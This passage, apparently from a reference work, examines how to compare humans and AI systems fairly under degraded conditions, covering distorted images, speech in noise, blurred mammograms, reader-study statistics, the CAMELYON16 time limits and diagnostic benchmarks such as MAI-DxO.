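where p_o is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two viewers are each right on 80% of images, chance agreement is (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. In LAION-C, κ between models and people was at most about 0.45, so many images that defeated one side were manageable for the other. A service that combined the two could in principle avoid some of these errors.

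### What "equally severe" could mean

Distortion settings do not show whether two conditions are equally bad. In LAION-C, level 3 means 400 patches for stickers and an 8 × 8 grid of replacement photographs for mosaic, and nothing makes those two equivalent. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose ordering distortions by how hard they are for people. They took the human results from the 2021 experiments and gave each combination of distortion and strength an out-of-distribution (OOD) score:

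OOD score = (mean logit accuracy, distorted − mean logit accuracy, undistorted) / standard deviation of logit accuracy, undistorted

The logit of an accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Suppose people's accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, and the standard deviation on undistorted images is 0.5. The logits are 2.94 and 0.85, so the score is (0.85 − 2.94) / 0.5, or about −4.2. If a blur and a loss of contrast had the same score, they would be about equally hard for people, however different they looked.

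The scores fell into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near, far and extreme. People did no better than chance in the extreme group, so the researchers excluded it from the comparison with models. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks (an older design that builds up from small patches of the image) made more human-like errors than vision transformers, which relate distant parts of the image directly. Under severe distortion, the transformers' errors were more human-like. Averaging over all distortion strengths would have hidden this reversal. The ranking measures how closely a model's errors resemble people's, so a model can rank low and still be more accurate than people.

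A severity scale based on human accuracy is also biased when used to compare how well people and machines cope. Suppose faint noise leaves people at 95% accuracy and cuts a network to 50%, while heavy blur cuts people to 50% and leaves the network at 80%. The noise is mild and the blur severe on the human scale, but the order is reversed on a scale based on the network's accuracy.

Selecting images by the failures of either people or machines can affect the conclusion, because in two experiments the side whose failures were used had the sharper drop in recognition. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a 2016 experiment in which Ullman and colleagues cropped or coarsened photographs until more than half of the participants could no longer name the object. At that last step, the share of people who recognised the object dropped by 0.71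 on average, compared with 0.14 for algorithms. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use visual features that the algorithms lack. But in a 2019 study that selected the images by a machine's failures, the network had a fairly large drop and people had a small one.

The same problem could arise in a hospital that asks radiologists to pick out its poor scans, since they would choose the scans that are poor for radiologists. Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, recorded how 75 vision models performed on 2.5 million degraded images, and found that quality measures designed around human vision did not adequately predict the models' performance. For deciding whether people or a model should read a set of scans, it is better to define the degraded condition by a physical measure, such as millimetres of movement or metres of visibility, and then measure both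 sides' errors within it. Defining it by equal human difficulty is more useful for studying whether a model fails in the same way as people.

### Lost information or unfamiliar input

Accuracy can fall because a distortion has destroyed the information needed for the answer, or because the viewer hasn't learned to use what remains. Retraining a model on the distortion helps to distinguish these causes. When Li and colleagues retrained one large vision transformer on images with vertical lines, its accuracy on such images rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, and from 19.4% to 90.0% at the highest strength. The lines had therefore left enough information to identify most objects, even where people and models not trained on the distortion usually failed. The retrained model's accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%.

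Robustness can also improve without training on each test distortion. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that began blurred, low in contrast and almost colourless, like a newborn's view, and gradually sharpened to match adult vision. As blur increased, the accuracy of these networks roughly followed that of 20 human participants, while networks of the same design trained only on sharp images lost accuracy steeply. They also tested 16 other degradations, including synthetic rain and snow. At high strengths, the new training about doubled accuracy under noise, blur and weather effects, and raised it three- to fourfold for poor image quality such as heavy compression.

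The networks had the same design, so the difference must come from training. The gradual change in contrast contributed most, while blur alone did little against noise and weather. A version of this training that balanced robustness with accuracy lowered accuracy on clean images by about 4 points, although a milder version raised it by 2. Blur was the only degradation for which the networks were compared with people, so the experiment doesn't show that they beat people in snow.

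Medical images raise the same question about lost information. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, removed fine detail from mammograms at eight strengths, which they expressed as distances on the breast from 0.17 to 4 mm, and also kept an unfiltered version. Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams. Each saw every exam only once, at a random strength, because someone who had already seen a sharp version might remember it. Networks processed all nine versions. To compare the resulting patchwork of readings, the researchers used a statistical model:

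log odds of calling a breast malignant = lesion-type effect + exam effect + filter effect + reader effect

The model estimates the effect of the filter separately from how suspicious an exam looks and how readily a particular reader calls cancer.

Filtering made it harder for both radiologists and networks to detect malignant microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium). For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, it hurt the networks but had almost no effect on radiologists. The networks had evidently relied on fine detail that the radiologists did not need. Seven radiologists also marked up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 exams. Blurring everything outside those regions hurt the networks' detection of soft tissue lesions about as much as blurring the whole image. Much of the detail the networks used was therefore in places that radiologists had not marked as suspicious.

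When Makino and colleagues retrained the networks on filtered images, the loss on soft tissue lesions largely disappeared, so most of it had come from unfamiliar input. The loss on microcalcifications shrank slightly but remained, which suggests that the filter had removed information the networks needed. Radiologists and networks appeared about equally robust when the two kinds of lesion were combined, so a combined analysis alone would have hidden these differences.

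However, only 62 of the 1,440 breasts had cancer, and there were only 30 malignant soft tissue cases. With ten readers spread over nine filter strengths, this gave about 33 human readings of such lesions at each strength, too few to rule out a moderate loss in performance. The researchers also compared radiologists and networks only with their own performance on unfiltered images, and deliberately avoided ranking one against the other. The experiment is good evidence about which details each used, but it does not establish whether radiologists or networks should read blurred mammograms.

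### Listening through noise

Speech recognisers used to have the same weakness as the early image networks. Lippmann and Carlson (1997) noted in *Speech recognition by humans and machines under conditions with severe channel variability* that people readily understand speech after a filter has removed frequencies above 3 kHz or below 1 kHz. Recognisers trained on the full frequency range performed dramatically worse on this filtered speech.

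Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested native British English listeners against two recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reported parity between humans and machines as the main finding, though Chodroff cautioned that almost all other languages remain a considerable challenge. Humans and machines again differed enormously in their training data. According to Organisator's *Automatic speech recognition makes great progress*, the most powerful model had learned from more than 500 years of speech.

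People and machines also made different kinds of errors. UZH News, the University of Zurich's news service, reports that listeners who missed part of a sentence tended to write down a fragment. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, while Whisper tended to write complete, grammatical sentences and fill the gaps with wrong information. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, a study of automatic speech recognition (ASR) in Arabic, found a similar contrast. Whisper left out 7% of words and sighted listeners 19%, but Whisper's rate of inserted words was 19% and theirs was 6%. A standard word error rate counts omitted and invented words equally, but in a transcript of an emergency call, a missing address is much safer than a plausible wrong one.

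The Arabic study also shows that the human baseline depends heavily on which listeners are tested. At −10 decibels, where the noise has ten times the power of the speech, blind listeners understood 85% of the speech, sighted listeners 60% and hearing-impaired listeners 25%. A recogniser that scored 70% at that noise level would do better than the sighted and hearing-impaired listeners but worse than the blind listeners.

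Practice can matter just as much. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a recogniser built for one Czech speaker whose speech is very hard to understand. It reports character error rate, which can exceed 1 because inserted characters also count as errors. Eight strangers averaged 1.18, so they understood essentially nothing. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 0.71, and the best listener, at 0.42, did significantly better than the recogniser. That listener had a good idea of what the speaker was likely to say and was used to understanding the speech from sound alone. The recogniser therefore did better than strangers, but not better than the person most likely to be with the speaker.

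### How well the laboratory matches the job

The 2018 and 2021 experiments showed each image for 200 milliseconds to make human vision more comparable with the networks. The results are a poor guide to what people can do with more time, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might score higher with longer viewing. LAION-C allowed 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long, so rushed viewing is a less likely explanation for the machines' lead there. A test should give people as much time as they would have in the job. Even 2.5 seconds is very short for a radiologist, who can zoom in and compare several images, but it may be generous for a driver who glances up at a shape in the fog.

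Previous experience is harder to equalise. The LAION-C comparison is reasonably even, because the students had no practice on the test distortions and the unmodified models had probably never encountered them either. Comparing a retrained model with unpractised people would be an uneven test of general robustness, but it could still be the right test for a hospital that can retrain its software, though not its radiologists, on scans from an old machine. Prior exposure to blur is fair if the system will work with blurred images. It becomes a problem when someone uses a good score on familiar blur to predict performance in a condition that neither the test nor the training data included.

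Comparing a model with human scores from older studies makes these differences almost impossible to separate. *Employing Deep Learning Model to Evaluate Speech Information in Acoustic Simulations* compared Whisper with published human results on speech processed to sound as it would through an auditory implant. The studies had used different sentences and noise, and some had given listeners hours of practice, so the researchers had to run new simulations under matching conditions to get a more valid comparison.

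Forced choice also rules out some of the most useful responses to poor conditions. A radiologist who can't read a scan can ask for another, and a driver who can't see can slow down. In LAION-C, both the students and the general-purpose models had to pick a category even when they recognised nothing. The resulting accuracy is easy to compare, but it doesn't show whether either group was less confident when guessing. The task also leaves out search, because the viewer knows that the picture contains one of 16 kinds of object, whereas a driver has to notice that there is something on the road at all.

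Results from a synthetic distortion are more likely to hold in real conditions if the distortion closely matches them. A digital filter usually alters the whole image in the same way, whereas fog hides distant objects more than near ones and scatters light from headlamps. Makino and colleagues expect their results to carry over to blur from a moving patient, because networks respond similarly to several types of blur. That is plausible, but the 2018 networks failed on one kind of noise after training on another that looked much the same to people, so tests on real poor-quality scans and in fog on a track are still necessary. Real degradation can also come with harder cases. A patient too ill to keep still may have both a blurred scan and more complicated disease, but applying a filter to a healthy volunteer's sharp scan reproduces only the blur.

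## Laboratory reader studies in medicine

In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of past cases, an AI processes the same set, and researchers score both against a reference standard. The images come from real patients, so the poor scans may also show complicated disease, which artificially blurring a good scan would not reproduce. Because the answers don't affect anyone's treatment, researchers can collect as many poor scans as they can find and show each one to several people. However, the artificial setting changes how clinicians perform.

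### How a multi-reader multi-case study works

In a multi-reader multi-case study, several readers each interpret many cases. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI finds lung tumours on blurred CT scans better than its radiologists do.

Researchers first choose cases by searching the archive for scans that meet a definition of blur set in advance. Taking every eligible scan from a fixed period, rather than the ones colleagues remember, preserves the natural mix of obvious and subtle tumours. Most teams then add extra cases with disease, because if 1% of patients had a tumour, a study with 100 tumours would otherwise need about 10,000 scans.

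The reference standard should use information that neither the readers nor the AI had, such as a biopsy or two years of follow-up. This matters most for poor images. If three senior radiologists set the reference standard from the same blurred scan, they may record a hidden tumour as healthy tissue, and an AI that finds it will be marked as raising a false alarm. Patients whose blurred scan had to be repeated are especially useful, because the sharp repeat shows what the first scan hid. They are a slightly unusual group, though, since somebody had already judged their first scan inadequate.

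Blinding keeps the answers from influencing the readers or the AI's developers. Readers don't know the diagnoses, the AI's output or one another's answers. The developers don't see the test cases until they have finalized the software and its threshold.

In a fully crossed study, the AI and every reader interpret every case, so nobody can look better by getting easier scans. If readers see each case twice, for example once sharp and once blurred, the researchers leave a washout period of several weeks so that people forget the first reading. Half the readers see one version first and half see the other. Each reader also gets the cases in a different random order, so that the same scans aren't always read when people are tired.

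The analysis treats both readers and cases as random samples. The hospital cares about next year's blurred scans and whichever radiologists are on duty, and these particular scans and people only stand in for them. In simplified form, the uncertainty in the readers' average accuracy is

variance = σ_R² / R + σ_C² / C + σ_RC² / (R × C)

where R is the number of readers and C the number of cases. The three σ² terms measure how much readers differ in ability, how much cases differ in difficulty, and how much particular readers struggle with particular cases.

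Suppose radiologists' true sensitivities on blurred scans have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Five readers then contribute 8/√5, or about 3.6 points, to the standard error. Even with unlimited scans, the 95% confidence interval would extend at least 7 points either way. If 100 tumours contribute another 3 points, and we ignore the last term, the total standard error is 4.7 points. Using four times as many tumours lowers it to 3.9, while using four times as many readers lowers it to 3.5. If researchers calculate the standard error from the cases alone, their result applies only to the five readers they tested.

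*Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) shows how much a small number of readers can matter. CheXNet is an AI that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its developers reported that it did significantly better than four radiologists on a set with only about 60 cases of pneumonia. When Oakden-Rayner and Palmer allowed for the small number of readers, the radiologists' area under the curve was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.83. CheXNet's 0.77 is well inside that interval, so the evidence that it was better than radiologists in general is weak.

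### Why the average reader looks worse than the readers

To compare a group of readers with one AI, researchers can average the readers' sensitivities and, separately, their specificities. This method understates human performance whenever readers use different thresholds. According to a review that Oakden-Rayner and Palmer cite, at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI used simple averages of this kind.

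In the invented example below, a cautious reader reports disease only when fairly sure, and a liberal reader reports anything suspicious. They are equally skilled, so both lie on the same ROC curve.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious reader | 64% | 95% |
| Liberal reader | 95% | 64% |
| Average of the two | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Balanced point on the readers' own curve | 84% | 84% |
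| AI | 82% | 82% |

The AI is slightly worse than both readers, even though it appears to beat their average on both measures. If its developers adjusted its threshold to match the cautious reader's 5% false-alarm rate, it would catch about 57% of the disease, compared with that reader's 64%. At the liberal reader's false-alarm rate, it would catch 93%, compared with 95%. Comparing the AI with the average is misleading because the curve relating detection to false alarms bows upwards, so the midpoint between two points on the curve always falls below it.

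Oakden-Rayner and Palmer recommend a summary ROC curve instead. They treat each reader as a small study of a diagnostic test and combine the readers' results by meta-analysis, using methods that keep each reader's sensitivity and specificity paired. They applied this to a 2017 comparison of an AI with 22 dermatologists who judged whether skin lesions needed a biopsy. The dermatologists' average point was below the AI's curve, but only 4 of the 22 performed worse than that average. The dermatologists' summary curve had an area under the curve of 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98), compared with 0.94 for the AI.

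That reversal calls for some caution, because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated the dermatologists' results by eye from a published chart, and the area under a summary curve includes thresholds that none of the dermatologists used. The original comparison also gave no confidence interval for the area under the AI's curve. The re-analysis is good evidence that the AI had not been shown to beat the typical dermatologist, but weaker evidence that dermatologists were better.

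Poor conditions could make the averaging error larger. Suppose both readers in the table use the balanced threshold on sharp scans and average 84% on both measures. On blurred scans, one starts calling back more patients to be safe, while the other becomes reluctant to report what is hard to see. If their thresholds move to the points in the table, their average falls to 79.5% on both measures, although neither has lost any skill. A single AI with one threshold would show no such fall. A study that reports only averages could conclude that blur impairs human readers more than the AI, when only the readers' thresholds have changed.

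### How the laboratory changes the readers

Enriched test sets change how often readers expect to find disease. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe reported adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal workload over nine months, so that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily work. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and they missed 12%.

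In a 2003 study, David Gur and colleagues varied the share of abnormal chest images from 2% to 28% and found no measurable effect on 14 readers' areas under the ROC curve. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but both can be right because the threshold readers set affects how many cancers they miss but not the area under the curve. Expecting more disease seems to change readers' thresholds a lot but their ranking of the images very little.

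When breast radiologists in Sweden re-read screening mammograms from 758 women at the Karolinska University Hospital, they also had higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the radiologists who had read the same mammograms during routine screening. Sensitivity was 81% in the re-reading and 61% in routine screening, while specificity was 67% in the re-reading and 98% in routine screening. Half the women had cancer, but the radiologists who re-read the mammograms did not know the proportion.

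The change in threshold doesn't explain all of this difference. If the suspicion levels of sick and healthy women follow two bell curves of equal width, a team with the original results could raise its sensitivity to 81% and still have a specificity of about 93%. The laboratory readers' specificity was well below that. They were different people from the original readers, and they had no earlier images or notes on symptoms. The original readers also had an advantage in the scoring, because a woman whose cancer they missed counted as healthy if it did not come to light within two years.

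How common readers expect disease to be probably matters most when scans are degraded. Suppose a faint shadow is three times as likely to appear in a woman with cancer as in a healthy woman. In a test set where half the women have cancer, the shadow means a 75% chance of cancer. In a screening programme where 1% do, it means a 3% chance. A clear finding that is 1,000 times as likely with cancer means a 99.9% chance in the test set and 91% in screening, so the reader would report it in both. Blur turns clear findings into faint ones, and whether it is sensible to report a faint finding depends on how common the disease is. An AI with a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for this. On blurred scans, people could therefore catch more cancers and raise more false alarms than the AI in the laboratory, but catch fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms than it in screening.

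Few studies directly compare the same readers' performance in the laboratory and the clinic. In 2008, Gur and colleagues compared nine radiologists' readings of mammograms in both settings and found that they performed better on average, and differed less from one another, in the clinic. This suggests that laboratory scores can understate how well people perform at work. But a study of nine people reading one type of image can't establish how large the effect is across radiology.

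Part of the loss may come from missing patient history. In a 2004 systematic review, Clement Loy and Les Irwig found that clinical information generally made test readers more accurate, mainly by raising sensitivity. A radiologist with a blurred scan can check whether a shadow was there last year, or whether the patient has been coughing blood. If the AI uses only the image, a study that withholds the history puts only the human readers at a disadvantage. Such a study compares image reading fairly, but it does not show how a hospital's radiologists would do on the same blurred scans with the patient's record open.

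Performance may also change during a long session. According to AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, Sian Taylor-Phillips, Markus Elze and colleagues re-analysed six reader studies. Readers sped up by 9% to 23% per case over the session in all four studies that recorded time. In the three studies with the longest sessions, of 60 to 100 cases, sensitivity fell or specificity rose. Sets of 27 to 50 mammograms showed no such decline, and sensitivity unexpectedly rose in one set of 27.

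Tiredness could explain these changes, but so could readers learning how much disease the set contained or getting used to the task. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warned that differences between early and late cases might also be responsible. Their findings support randomising the order of cases, but they are weak evidence that radiologists at work become less accurate by any particular amount.

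The effect of prevalence on thresholds has the best support, because Evans and colleagues measured it with the same mammograms in a working clinic and a laboratory. There is much less evidence on memory and workload. In 2012, Darren Boone, Steve Halligan and colleagues reviewed research on altered clinical context, memory of earlier readings and the intensity of reading sessions, and found few studies. None of the experiments described here was designed to compare sharp images with degraded ones, so the size of these effects on poor scans still has to be inferred.

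### What cancer reader studies look like

In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, Zhao, Packer and colleagues reviewed 34 multi-reader multi-case studies of X-rays, CT and MRI. The studies show how researchers use this design in practice, but they compared clinicians working with and without AI help, so they don't show whether AI alone beats clinicians.

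The median study had between five and six readers and about 160 images. On average, 49% of the cases had cancer, so a typical set contained about 80 cancers. If one image in ten were degraded, only about eight of the cancers would be on degraded images. An AI that found all eight could still have a true sensitivity on such images as low as 69%, at 95% confidence. A study of typical size can therefore support a claim about average accuracy, but almost none about accuracy on degraded images unless the researchers deliberately collect more of them.

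Zhao and colleagues had concerns about bias in 17 of the 34 studies, including high concern in four. The main problem was the order of readings. In four studies, readers gave an answer, saw the AI's output and then revised the answer, with no washout period. Another four did not report how they prevented readers from remembering cases. Since the reading with AI often came second, some of the improvement could come from seeing the case again. The reference standard also varied. Twelve studies relied on agreement among experts and one on a single senior reader, while others used laboratory examination of tissue or the diagnosis made at the time.

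Pooled sensitivity rose from about 67% without AI to 79% with it, and specificity rose from 82% to 87%. But Zhao and colleagues described the difference as not statistically significant, because results varied widely between studies. The improvement was similar after excluding studies with missing or unclear washout periods, so readers' memory of the cases probably doesn't explain all of it.

Two unusual studies show how easily the choice of readers or cases can alter the human result. In one, two general radiologists judged whether tumours of the nose and sinuses had spread towards the eye, a task that head and neck specialists normally do. Their specificity was 48% alone and 96% with AI. The other study tested radiologists on 48 normal scans and 52 scans with cancer of the oesophagus that every radiologist at the hospital had originally missed. This set can be used to test whether AI helps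 with cancers that people overlook, but not to estimate how often people overlook cancer, because the researchers included only cancers that had been missed.

### Time limits in the CAMELYON16 contest

CAMELYON16, the lymph-node contest from the start of this reference, is the best-known example of working conditions changing the human performance that an AI is compared with. The one pathologist without a time limit spent about 14 minutes on each slide and scored far higher than the eleven who had under a minute per slide.

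The organisers' 2017 report in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* also gives sensitivity and specificity, which help to explain the gap. The hurried pathologists caught 63% of the slides with cancer on average, and the unhurried one caught 94%. Specificity was about 99% for both, so the hurried group's extra misses didn't come from a stricter threshold, which would have given them fewer false alarms.

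Nearly all of the loss in sensitivity was on slides with only small deposits of cancer. The hurried pathologists found 93% of the 22 slides with deposits larger than 2 millimetres, but only 38% of the 27 slides with nothing larger than that. The unhurried pathologist missed three slides in total, so found at least 24 of the 27 with small deposits, or 89%. If only a fifth of a hospital's affected slides had small deposits, the hurried group's detection rates would give an overall sensitivity of 82% instead of 63%.

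Differences in skill, rather than time, may explain some of the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the unhurried pathologist's area under the ROC curve, 0.927 to 0.998, accounts for the limited number of slides but not for differences between pathologists, which nobody can estimate from one person. Even so, the best of the hurried pathologists scored below that interval, so skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Asking the same pathologists to read the slides at both speeds, several weeks apart and in random order, would have separated the effect of time from differences in skill.

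The best algorithm scored only 0.028 higher than the pathologist who had no time limit, and the intervals for the two overlapped, so the contest is weak evidence that the algorithm was better than pathologists with unlimited time.

### Generalists on very hard cases

Microsoft's diagnostic study changed the human comparator in other ways. The first version, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. A physician or an AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full report supplies the answers, and another grades the final diagnosis against the published one, using rules that physicians wrote. In MAI-DxO, the AI under test, a language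 model plays a panel of five doctors, one of whom challenges the leading diagnosis.

The 21 physicians in that version came from the United States and Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They could not use search engines or other outside resources, partly because the published answers were online. They were right 19.9% of the time, and the best physician was right 41% of the time. MAI-DxO, in its most accurate form, was right 85.5% of the time. It worked on all 304 cases, while the physicians worked only on the 56 most recent. AI systems tended to do slightly better on those 56, so the difference in cases did not create the gap.

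*Science* published a later version in October 2026, and Microsoft AI announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results, including those from a new set of more typical emergency department cases.

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard published cases, physicians with reference materials | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
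| Very hard published cases, physicians without them | 83% | 22% | 61 points |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The AI's lead over physicians was wider on the "hard" cases than on the typical ones, mostly because the physicians scored 11 points lower on them. The AI scored slightly higher on the hard cases. Since these cases were harder only for the physicians, the wider gap does not show that AI's advantage grows as conditions get worse.

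That pattern is to be expected from how the cases were chosen. As Nori and colleagues acknowledge, the journal selects cases for difficulty and teaching value. Cases that are instructive for doctors are usually ones that many doctors would get wrong, often because the disease is rare or belongs to another specialty. Such cases should be much less difficult for a language model trained on the literature of every specialty. The set is therefore hard by human standards, like the photographs in the vision experiments that were cropped just past the point where people could recognise them. A set built from cases that language models get wrong could narrow the gap or reverse it.

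The choice of physicians widens the gap further. Hospitals normally send cases like these to specialists or to teams from several departments, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that the comparison excluded those specialists. Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare such systems with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. The individual is the right comparator for a rural clinic with one general practitioner and no quick way to refer patients. A university hospital needs a comparison with the team, but nobody has measured how teams score on these cases. Reference materials alone raised the physicians' score by 14 points, as much as the difference between the gaps on hard and typical cases.

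The emergency cases are better evidence about ordinary practice. IT之家 reports that they came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of real emergency department visits, so the journal's editors did not select them for difficulty. The AI's 33-point lead on these cases shows that its advantage over generalists did not come only from rare diseases. Another weakness of the original set was that none of its patients were healthy or had a harmless condition. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure false alarms on it, and it would have favored a diagnostician who always suspected something rare and serious.

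Both results provide little evidence about performance with degraded information. The simulated patient gives clear and consistent answers to every specific question. When someone orders a test that the original report doesn't mention, the language model invents a plausible result that fits the case. This was sensible, because replying "not available" had revealed which tests weren't relevant to the diagnosis. Physicians who checked 508 of the answers found only eight potential problems. But a real emergency department has confused patients, missing records, contaminated samples and scanners already in use. The benchmark tests hard diagnoses from good information. A test of poor information would have to remove or corrupt some of the answers for both the AI and the humans.

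The physicians also worked through an unfamiliar text interface, without seeing the patient, and spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. These conditions may have lowered their accuracy somewhat, though probably not enough to explain gaps of 33 and 47 points. The study is strong evidence that the AI diagnoses better than an individual generalist in this kind of exercise.

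### Test sets built from difficult cases

Ordinary test sets contain few degraded cases, but a hospital can build one with many. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) describes such a set, built at a community hospital group in Ontario that was considering an AI for chest X-rays. The software sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal so that radiologists can look at the abnormal ones first.

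In their five-step method, the hospital defines what it will use the AI for, lists the kinds of cases that could cause trouble, calculates how many of each it needs, collects and labels them, and then runs the AI and has a radiologist examine its errors. The Ontario set had 410 images, of which 250 were simply the most recent X-rays. The rest included 40 poor-quality images, 40 with critical findings, 20 with unusual findings and 20 with a single abnormality. Another 40 showed collapsed lungs, half of them with a chest tube already in place, to check whether the AI was recognising the treatment instead of the disease.

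The developer had reported 96% sensitivity and 93% specificity, but on the recent local X-rays sensitivity was 75% and specificity 83%. Sensitivity fell to between 50% and 52.5% on the critical, unusual and single findings. Sanayei and colleagues also tested three models trained on public data, and all four systems missed an obvious case of air leaking into the centre of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency. All four also reported disease in a healthy patient who had not breathed in fully, a common cause of poor chest X-rays. One image can't establish an error rate, but it shows a type of failure that the hospital could then look for in a larger set of X-rays.

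Small test sets can reveal large failures but provide weak evidence of good performance. The AI found 10 of the 20 unusual findings, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73%. This range excludes the developer's figure of 96% but leaves the true figure very uncertain. For poor-quality images, Sanayei and colleagues calculated that 10 abnormal X-rays would be enough if the AI's true sensitivity was 95% and the hospital only wanted assurance that it was above 60%. They accepted this low limit because people might also report these images as unreliable. Showing that sensitivity was above 90% would have taken 203 abnormal images. The hospital could collect over 80% of the full set in six months, but the last few poor-quality, critical and unusual cases required up to three years of records.

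Sanayei and colleagues did not test any human readers, so their results show where the AI gets worse but not whether radiologists would do better. Adding radiologists would make this a multi-reader multi-case study, but the image selection and the source of the correct answers would also need to change. The researchers found poor-quality images by searching radiologists' reports for words such as "suboptimal" and "motion", which would miss images that looked fine to a radiologist but caused the software to make errors. They also took the correct answers largely from radiologists' reports and reviews of the same images, which would favour the radiologists. A comparison with people would need answers from a later CT scan, a biopsy or follow-up.

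## Clinical cohorts and trials

A clinical cohort study takes every patient a service saw in some period, or a random sample of them, and compares an AI's answers with the decisions clinicians made at the time. The study therefore uses the real mix of cases. Because the clinicians had their usual equipment, records and workload, the comparison also avoids the effects of a laboratory setting on their performance.

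This change of design can remove an AI's lead. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a review of 16 mammography studies. In the reader studies, AI working alone had a pooled area under the ROC curve of 0.87 on standard mammograms, compared with 0.81 for radiologists. When researchers instead compared AI with the original readings of consecutive screening patients, AI and radiologists performed about equally.

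Even a large cohort may include few detected cancers among its degraded cases. If 2% of mammograms in a screening service are technically poor, a cohort of 250,000 examinations would include 5,000 poor ones. At about six detected cancers per 1,000 examinations, only 30 of those would have a detected cancer. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimate that comparing AI with radiologists to within 5 percentage points in one subgroup requires 150 to 200 detected cancers.

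The reference standard is also weaker in a screening service than in a reader study, where researchers can select patients whose diagnosis is certain. A screened woman has a biopsy only if somebody finds her mammogram suspicious or if symptoms appear later. This causes verification bias, because the decision under test also determines who gets the definitive check.

### Matching operating points across a whole region

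Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, collected the screening mammograms of all women who attended in the Region of Southern Denmark between August 2014 and August 2018. They analysed 257,671 examinations, which included 2,041 cancers. Two radiologists had read each examination independently, and a third had settled disagreements. The researchers ran a commercial AI, Transpara, on the stored images and compared it with the first radiologist.

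Transpara scores each examination from 0 to 10 but has no built-in threshold for recalling a woman for further tests. Elhakim and colleagues therefore set the threshold twice, once so that the AI caught the same share of cancers as the first reader, and once so that it cleared the same share of healthy women.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 63.7% | 97.8% | 2.7% |
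| AI, matched on sensitivity | 63.7% | 96.5% | 4.0% |
| AI, matched on specificity | 58.6% | 97.8% | 2.7% |

Matching the AI to the first reader on sensitivity or specificity puts the whole difference into one kind of error, so the two can be compared without deciding how many false alarms a missed cancer is worth. The first reader did better in both comparisons. At the reader's sensitivity, the AI would have raised about 9,000 false alarms, compared with the reader's 5,700. At the reader's specificity, the AI found 1,197 cancers, compared with the reader's 1,301.

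However, the reference standard favoured the radiologists. It counted only cancers that a biopsy confirmed at screening or before the next screening, within 24 months. If the AI alone noticed a cancer, and no symptoms revealed it in that time, its correct answer counted as a false alarm. At the matched specificity, the AI detected 104 fewer cancers than the first reader and raised about 5,700 apparent false alarms. If only 2% of the women with these apparent false alarms had a cancer that the first reader had missed, the AI would have detected as many cancers as the first reader.

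Elhakim and colleagues explored this by also counting cancers found at the next screening or up to seven years later. The AI's sensitivity was then higher than the first reader's at both thresholds. This analysis can overstate the AI's sensitivity, because some of those tumours were probably not visible at the original screening and the researchers did not check whether the AI had marked the right place. In the British study by Kelly and colleagues, a different AI flagged 25% of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), but marked the precise tumour in only 58% of the ones it flagged.

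The AI and the first reader also differed widely in which cancers they found, even at equal sensitivity. When both caught 63.7% of cancers, the AI flagged 139 interval cancers and the reader 39, while the reader flagged 100 more screen-detected cancers than the AI did. The definitions explain part of this difference, because a cancer counted as screen-detected only if the radiologists had recalled the woman. The AI also caught fewer invasive tumours without oestrogen receptors, 75 of 207 compared with the reader's 96.

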